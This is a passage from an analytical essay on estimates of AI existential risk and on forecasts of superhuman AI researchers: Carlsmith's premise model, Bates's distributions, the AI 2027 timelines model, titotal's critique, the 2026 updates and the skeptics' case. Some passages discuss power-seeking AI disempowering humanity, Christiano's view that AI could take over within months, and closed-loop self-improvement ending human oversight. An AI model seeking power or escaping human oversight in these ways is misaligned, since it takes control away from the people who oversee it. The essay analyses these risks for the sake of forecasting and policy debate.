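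Carlsmith acknowledged that the model gave about 1% with low inputs and about 40% with high inputs, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. Alex Bates, a health economist who later reworked the model, could not find any published account of which premises had changed.

Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the original 5% estimate "much too low". A commenter on the forum version, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, noted that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought that was an awful lot.

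Splitting the argument into premises may also push the estimate down. People hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, so each added premise tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. The superforecasters' answers multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the overall probability. Carlsmith added that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, which makes the product a lower bound on the risk of this kind of disaster.

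### Distributions instead of single numbers

Bates, who thought that single-number estimates left out something important, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Of these, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, and set no deadline, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe. When Bates asked for that probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

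Bates then randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

Low results were common because one low answer is enough to make a product small, and no later answer can make up for it. A chain with two steps shows the effect. Suppose that half of the experts give each step 10% and the other half give it 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and 50% × 50% is 25%. Picking answers at random gives four equally likely products:

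10% × 10% = 1%
10% × 90% = 9%
90% × 10% = 9%
90% × 90% = 81%

The median and geometric mean are both 9%, but the ordinary average is still 25%, because when the answers are independent, the average of the products always equals the product of the averages. Treating the inputs as distributions therefore leaves the overall probability unchanged, but it shows that 25% is the average of many low results and a few very high ones.

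Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the apparent absence of alien civilizations. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained ten billion civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. The whole distribution matters there because the question is how likely the number is to be zero. For the chance of a catastrophe, the natural answer is the ordinary average, which Bates puts at around 15%. Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disagreed about which average to use, though one who preferred a form of geometric mean saw a reasonable case for the ordinary average.

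A later project, Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model in which users can enter their own estimates and adjust the uncertainty around them. When the developers widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. They noted that greater uncertainty would instead raise the median risk in a model where humanity survives only if six separate things all go right. They thought modelers should be unsure which structure is correct.

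Each of Bates's simulated worlds, including the "low-risk worlds", combines the opinions of up to six people, and perhaps nobody would accept the combination. The spread of results therefore measures disagreement among respondents as much as anything about AI. Bates also warned that the method is very sensitive to correlation. In the two-step example, if the experts who gave one step 90% also gave the other 90%, the only products would be 1% and 81%, and the average would rise from 25% to 41%.

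### Why the estimates differ

A model whose inputs are judgments can't provide evidence that the judgments lacked. It can show where people disagree, which a bare P(doom) conceals. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together came to 42% for them and 21% for Carlsmith. The gap opened afterward. Given those premises, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe at about 25%, while the superforecasters' answers imply 0.5%. They mostly disagreed about whether people would stop dangerous systems before the damage became permanent, and only the first premise depends directly on how fast AI improves. If a trend made that premise certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. (Very early arrival could also raise the later figures by leaving less time to prepare.)

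Bates's survey points to the same disagreement. On most questions the self-described experts gave answers close to the overall averages. But they put the chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity at 75.9%, against 57% for the whole group. Using the experts' answer to that one question would raise the group's total from 18.7% to about 25%, more than halfway to the experts' 29.6%. The sample was small and self-selected, and Bates thought worried people were more likely to become experts.

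Models can also reveal forecasts that seem inconsistent. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, so the two forecasts could both be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference could justify such a large gap.

The organizers of the 2022 tournament reported that few participants changed their minds over months of discussion, despite financial incentives to persuade others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. However, one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, recalled that hardly anyone in their group had argued at all. If that was common, some of the disagreement may have lasted because people never examined it.

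Carlsmith moved only slightly toward the superforecasters. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very convincing, was unsure how far their skill extended to questions decades away, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried. The last premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and Carlsmith 95%, is partly an ethical question about how bad it would be for AI to replace humans in power, which no forecasting record can settle.

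Alexander cited a larger survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of doom at 5–10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't, and that averaging many guesses doesn't remove a bias they share.

### How much of the objection survives

Cowen's claim that no model exists is wrong, but it is still reasonable to demand one that people can test. Carlsmith's model is explicit enough to criticize, but it doesn't predict a series of observations as an epidemic model does. Evidence on its most disputed premises would arrive only after people had deployed dangerous systems. A P(doom) of 5% or 20% therefore summarizes someone's judgment, and policymakers shouldn't treat it like an estimate of flood risk.

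The lack of a reliable estimate doesn't mean governments should act as if the risk were negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader made a good point in reply beneath their essay: if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of proof may justify leaving AI unrestricted by default, but it is an argument about how governments should treat their citizens and isn't evidence that the risk is small.

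Another reader objected that a government judging a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, which can't be determined from a single P(doom), even one based on better data. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the risk if nobody intervenes and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two people could both estimate 10% while one assumes strong regulation and the other assumes none.

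The case for stating probabilities is strongest when forecasts can soon be checked. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree when it comes to progress. They consider AI milestones more suitable for forecasting than extinction because there are many milestones, so forecasters can build a relevant track record.

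Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a forecast's milestone be worth predicting. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the figure was right, but the question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They didn't think exam results could even show whether AI would replace workers.

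## The case that current trends reach superintelligence within a few years

Cowen asked people who fear AI for a model that others could inspect and test. The AI Futures Project has published a model and its code for the arrival of very capable AI, though not for a catastrophe. The model first appeared in April 2025 to support the scenario *AI 2027*. The group has since corrected it, replaced it and revised the inputs several times. The replacement model is one basis for the group's November 2026 forecast.

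### Extending time horizons to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder rather than superintelligence itself. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the coding in AI research but need not choose what to research. A company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumed that no war, pandemic, supply crisis or deliberate slowdown would interfere.

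The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% success. METR's long-run data gave a doubling time of about seven months, and the few data points since 2024 gave 3.5 months. They chose 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.

They disagreed widely about the threshold. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland put it at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. These are working times, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects. But METR's tasks have clearer instructions and quicker feedback than real work, so an AI might need a much longer horizon on them to be equally useful.

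They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that growth would be superexponential and a 10% chance that growth would slow down. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The evidence for superexponential growth was the apparent speedup since 2024 and an intuition that people who can manage a one-month project seem to need little extra skill for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day one is harder.

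The 10% rule makes a large difference. If the initial doubling time is T₀, then n doublings take T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1. With the median inputs, the two forecasters' thresholds give these results:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon at 80% success | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Time needed at a constant doubling time | 73 months | 45 months |
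| Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months | 29 months |

The full simulation repeatedly drew each uncertain input at random from a range and added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough. It also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

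### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which lists the abilities that a good test score might not capture. It first estimates when AI will score as well as the best human could in eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. It then estimates how long AI will take to close each remaining gap between RE-Bench and real work at a leading AI company.

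The table gives the median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied the figures in the last column.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
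| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Little data existed for most of these gaps. To estimate the gap for work without ready-made feedback, Jurkovic compared METR's messier tasks with its tidier ones. In February 2025, AI's best success rate on messy tasks was 15 months behind its best on tidy tasks for tasks shorter than an hour, and seven months behind for longer tasks. Jurkovic expected AI to close much of this gap while learning to do longer projects, and so estimated three months for it. The FutureSearch forecasters were more worried, noting that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. This suggested that the agents relied heavily on feedback that real projects don't provide.

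With AI's growing help with research included, the simulation gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Their own forecasts in April 2025 were already later, at 2030, 2028 and 2033, because they also adjusted for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, was the most detailed criticism. Titotal worked through the code and objected to the model's structure more than to any single estimate.

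The main target was the superexponential curve. The write-up described it only in words, so titotal derived the equation. If H₀ is the starting horizon and each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, the horizon after time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a 4.5-month doubling time and α = 0.1, the formula becomes 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.58, where t is in months. As t approaches 45, the divisor shrinks to zero and the horizon grows without limit. The doubling times of 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on form an infinite series that sums to 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. After 45 months, the formula gives meaningless numbers with an imaginary part.

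The curve always reaches infinity at T₀/α, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. On the superexponential curve with Lifland's median inputs, this 60-billion-fold reduction delays the result by only about eight months.

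As titotal acknowledged, a curve can be a good approximation for a while even if it breaks down later, and the simulation stops using this one when it reaches the threshold. But there still needs to be good evidence that the curve fits the period before the threshold. The timing depends heavily on α, which the April model fixed at 10% with no uncertainty. At 5%, Lifland's ten-year threshold would take 51 months to reach instead of 37, and at 15% it would take 28.

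Lifland replied in an update that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the reasons to expect it apply mainly to long tasks. This resolves the nanosecond example, but it requires someone to judge when the acceleration begins, since the formula doesn't specify that. Lifland's revised version let the chance of superexponential growth rise as horizons lengthened, and treated α as uncertain. titotal found no justification for a trend that stays exponential for a while and then becomes superexponential.

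### Past data and six possible futures

A model of steady change should also fit the past. When titotal ran the simulation backward, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. With the simulation's speedups included, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's past measurements at all, and the curve labeled "exponential" fitted them only loosely. The "exponential" curve was also superexponential, because the assumed help from AI made it bend upward.

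The second method's simulation never used the S-shaped curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The fit gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's chosen range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit also depended on an assumed maximum score well above the best human's. If the maximum were slightly below the best human's score, AI would never reach the required score.

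A curve that closely matches past data may still predict the future poorly. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between them.

To generalize the point, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by giving plausible reasons to ignore certain data points. The last two columns show when each curve would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

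| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

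The threshold hardly matters on the steepest curve, but it makes a four-year difference on METR's long-run trend. titotal endorsed none of the six and didn't consider them equally likely. The group's later work has already ruled out the top row as a forecast of superhuman coders, since in August 2026 its members still expected the full automation of coding to come later. For now, more recent data also favor a change of pace over a continuous bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several curves by how well they predict data held back from the fit. On three of four measures of AI ability, two separate straight-line trends beat the alternatives, including a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date.

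### What the authors conceded

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points but disagrees that the model was bad. The group paid titotal $500 for finding errors and another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount.

The most important error was in how the code modeled AI speeding up research. Only the extra speed, above the normal pace of 1, was meant to grow exponentially, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the intended value was 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the median date by about nine months. A better treatment of diminishing returns to software research had already moved the time-horizon median by 13 months. Together, all the corrections moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029,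 and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

With the error fixed, running the model backward gave more plausible research speedups. The superexponential curve also fit past time horizons much better, while the exponential one fit them worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that this was luck, because nobody had run the model backward before publishing it. It also agreed that many different curves fit the data, and said that titotal's section on this would have fit well on the project's own blog.

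The authors continued to defend superexponential growth, and Lifland said that 45% had been too low. One argument for it is that an AI more capable than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The other is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do, so an AI that learns to plan, keep track of its work and correct its mistakes over a thousand hours has most of the skills it needs for a two-thousand-hour task.

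The argument from infinity depends on what a time horizon measures. Its proponents define a task's length by how long people take to do it, so they reason that an AI that matches people at every length has no limit on its horizon. Critics often treat length as a measure of difficulty, in which case some tasks will always be too hard. But even on the proponents' definition, a task length falls within an AI's horizon only if the AI succeeds a fixed share of the time, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. As the original *Timelines Forecast* noted, an AI could therefore outperform people at every length and still have a finite horizon. The argument also doesn't establish when the acceleration would start, which could be at a horizon of a day or of a decade.

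titotal and Lifland also disagree about how people should use such a model. titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong theoretical or empirical support, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who spends years and a lot of money on law school is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it. This is a good reason to write a forecast down and let others find the mistakes, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate. The corrections moved the median by 27 months before any new evidence about AI arrived.

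### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single simulation that runs from present-day AI to superintelligence. In the simulation, AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, and finally improves itself with little human help. The first major milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's, largely because it included a smaller research speedup from AI before that point.

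Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need is based on time horizons, so the old problem of choosing a threshold remains. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At his new doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the threshold about six months closer.

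By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, since perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

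The estimate of 2 came from conflicting evidence. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4, while a METR study found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its figures too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation would give autumn 2027 if the current uplift were 4, and spring 2029 if it were 1.2. An error in the starting point therefore shifts the date by about a year, much less than the uncertainty about time horizons did.

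Growth in the uplift is harder to estimate. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months in deference to colleagues. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Constant exaggeration would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, but growing enthusiasm for AI would look the same in the surveys as growing uplift.

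The authors also tried extending AI companies' revenue. All three approaches gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which they considered a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. In February 2026 METR published a much simpler version of the model, by Thomas Kwa, with only eight parameters. It gave a later date for a related milestone, with AI automating 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

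### The November 2026 forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic then directly estimated something the group's model was built to predict. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

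They responded with several simple extrapolations to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a new run of the full model.

- **Research taste.** This is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that the recent rate of progress continues in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation, and reaches a SAR in July or September 2027. The later or earlier date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.
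- **Labor uplift.** An exponential curve through researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up reaches a SAR in mid-2028. The authors suspect that the reports are too high but that exponential growth is too cautious an assumption.
- **Automation levels.** Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI does at each of several levels of autonomy. Extending the trends gives late 2027.
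- **Uplift per ECI point.** Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently brought a larger proportional gain in research speed. If that gain keeps growing in a straight line, a SAR arrives in December 2027 when the calculation uses the self-reported speedups. It arrives in July if AI had provided no meaningful help a year earlier, because the whole speedup would then have happened in 12 months.
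- **Tom Davidson's toy model.** This predicts superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a SAR in 2027, on the condition that a software-only singularity is possible. In such a process, AI improves AI software fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more hardware.

The automation-level extrapolation is among the easiest to question. Narayanan points out that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, level 5, was still at 0%. That level has no trend to extend, so a date for full automation must be based on the lower levels or on an assumption about how one level leads to the next. Narayanan also doubts that even complete automation of tasks would cause sudden change, because people would still do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody knows how to specify.

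For the full model, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing ranges for the inputs but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. Among the runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. This is earlier than the date from the research-taste line because the surviving runs usually start with better research taste, about that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and let automation speed up progress further. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted progress was slower because the remaining runs had been growing less steeply.

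Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model that is basically right, but when an observation falls in the model's most extreme few percent, the model may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the model, which gave the observation a 4% chance, and some alternative gave it a 40% chance. After the observation, the forecaster should be only about 47% sure of the model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The February date also assumes the figure of 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the AI-attributable acceleration would be only about 1.2.

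The authors' overall forecast was less precise than the model's. They expected a SAR probably at some point in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which would match top experts at nearly all cognitive work, would arrive before 2028. Because the simple trend lines stop at a SAR, the forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on the full model's account of what comes next. Someone who gives a SAR in 2027 a 70% chance, and TED-AI by the end of that year a 50% chance, expects TED-AI to follow a SAR within months in about five cases out of seven. Tadepalli thinks METR's findings have no bearing on this step from a SAR to TED-AI.

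### How much the methods overlap

Most of the November dates fall within 2027, which can look like confirmation from many directions. But the methods share much of their evidence.

| Method | Date for a SAR | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress and the AI Futures Model |
| Labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reported speedups |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's chart of its own work |
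| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The ECI, with self-reported speedups for the December date |
| Davidson's toy model | 2027 | The assumption of a software-only singularity |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimate and the AI Futures Model |

The research-taste line and the filtered model are simple and full versions of the same model, so an error in how it treats research taste would affect both. The labor-uplift line and the December date for uplift per ECI point both depend on people's impressions of their own productivity. Davidson's model is a separate calculation, but an earlier model of his inspired many of the choices in the AI Futures Project's work. Davidson's current result also assumes the feedback loop that skeptics dispute. The evidence comes overwhelmingly from one company, Anthropic.

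Cotra similarly concluded that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her analysis used the same METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft, so it isn't an independent check either.

Some of the overlap is harmless. The labor-uplift line would still point to 2028 if METR's estimate were wrong, and the automation chart measures a different aspect of the work than the surveys do. Together they make a SAR within a few years a serious possibility even without the February result. They can't show that 2027 is the right year, because they all assume that a recent trend continues up to a threshold nobody has observed. Three methods had also agreed in August, and new evidence moved the forecast dates earlier within three months.

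### Christiano and Patel

Other well-known observers moved in the same direction in November. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks on the situation and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz presents the new predictions as a response to METR's report. He says Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Because his change of view followed METR's report, it shows that an experienced researcher found that evidence persuasive, but it adds no new measurement.

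Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier thought it was at least most of a decade away. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gave AI's rapid advance in mathematics as a major reason. This evidence is more independent of Anthropic's surveys and METR's estimate. It supports a forecast about AI research only if mathematics and AI research are alike in the relevant ways, and they differ in at least one. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing an idea for a better AI system often takes a large experiment on scarce chips.

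Mowshowitz thinks that many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though small differences in how fast progress accelerates could shift the date considerably.

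## The case for slower progress

Forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 follow AI from one laboratory milestone to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasts leave out most of the path from an invention to its effects. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They offered this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

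### From methods to adoption

The essay separates AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Narayanan and Kapoor later split adoption into early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, the slowest stage, in which firms, professions and laws reorganize around it.

Each stage of AI development limits how fast AI can progress. Applications need testing in real conditions, as Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A developer of self-driving cars has to wait for the cars to encounter situations they can't handle, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

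Applications also have to be reliable. Narayanan distinguished reliability from accuracy in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Standard agent benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

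People are slow to change their habits even when a product works. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, according to a September 2025 guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

Their main example of adaptation is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which also required new training, hiring practices and labor laws. That took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent process for AI has barely begun, even in software engineering.

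Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they were surprised when disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers. Their argument is mostly a forecast about society, and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself contradict it.

The AI Futures Project could accept much of the argument, since its scenario needs rapid adoption only at the company that builds the AI. That company gets each model first, its staff are expert users, and it can reorganize without waiting for a hospital or a court. Narayanan replies that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the engineer would finish only 1.5 times as much. But that limit applies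 only while people do the other two-thirds, and a SAR would by definition do all of the research work.

### Whether superintelligence is a useful threshold

In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because the usual comparison is between an AI and an unaided person. They argue that human performance depends far more on learning and tools than on biology. People today would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past, though human brains have changed little. AI is another tool that makes people more capable as it improves, so the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

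They also think performance on many tasks has a limit. Chaos makes it impossible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent the forecaster. Narayanan suspects that a surprising number of tasks are like this and that people are already close to the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for the best possible forecasting scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their claim was about how much computation the task needs, not about biology. Chess rewards enormous amounts of computation, but they think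 forecasting needs relatively little, so a well-trained team can already forecast nearly as well as the data allow.

These are good reasons to doubt that a single threshold separates ordinary AI from superintelligence. They are weaker against a definition such as TED-AI, which requires AI to match top experts and automate most remote jobs, but not to predict next year's weather. People working with AI also outperform AI working alone only as long as their contributions improve the results.

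### What changed in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved RSI. In a keynote ten months later, Narayanan took AI companies' plans for RSI seriously and asked what would follow if one of them succeeded within a year.

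Narayanan answered that it depends on what "RSI" means. It could be a system that tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he compared to the automated tuning software that researchers have used for years. Or it could replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term RSI to improve things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Creativity is harder to improve because nobody knows how to test for it. Even a very capable system would have to wait for real-world processes such as trials of new medical treatments, which often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

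The keynote also described AI as nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields, though it allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. A result that important is difficult to treat as a minor exception. It still fits Narayanan's view that AI does best at verifiable tasks, because a computer can check a proof, but it shows how much creative-looking work is verifiable.

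In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of its own automation by saying that people keep control as long as they oversee the research process at enough points. "Full RSI", a closed loop without such oversight, could end that control, and he considers regulating it better than limiting computing power. He also warned that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, especially if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

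Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expects faster technical change than this but still doubts that it leads to superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. He expects experiments to become far easier, but does not think this will dramatically change the nature of the models. He also expects good ideas to matter more once good engineering is easy to get.

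Even Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts part of the doubters' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the 2027 capability forecasts themselves. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

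They differ mainly over the software-only singularity. For one to happen, AI would have to keep getting more out of the same chips and roughly the same real-world data over many factors of ten, enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. On this view, near-term forecasts leave out the additional chips and the new data from the world that progress may need, however good the automated researchers are. (Tadepalli raises a similar objection about data from fields outside AI research.)

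Kokotajlo replied that automated researchers would fix the problem themselves by soon designing AI that learns flexibly from much less data, so the shortage would "melt away relatively quickly". Neither denies that current AI learns inefficiently, but they disagree about whether research can fix this without the inputs that are now lacking.

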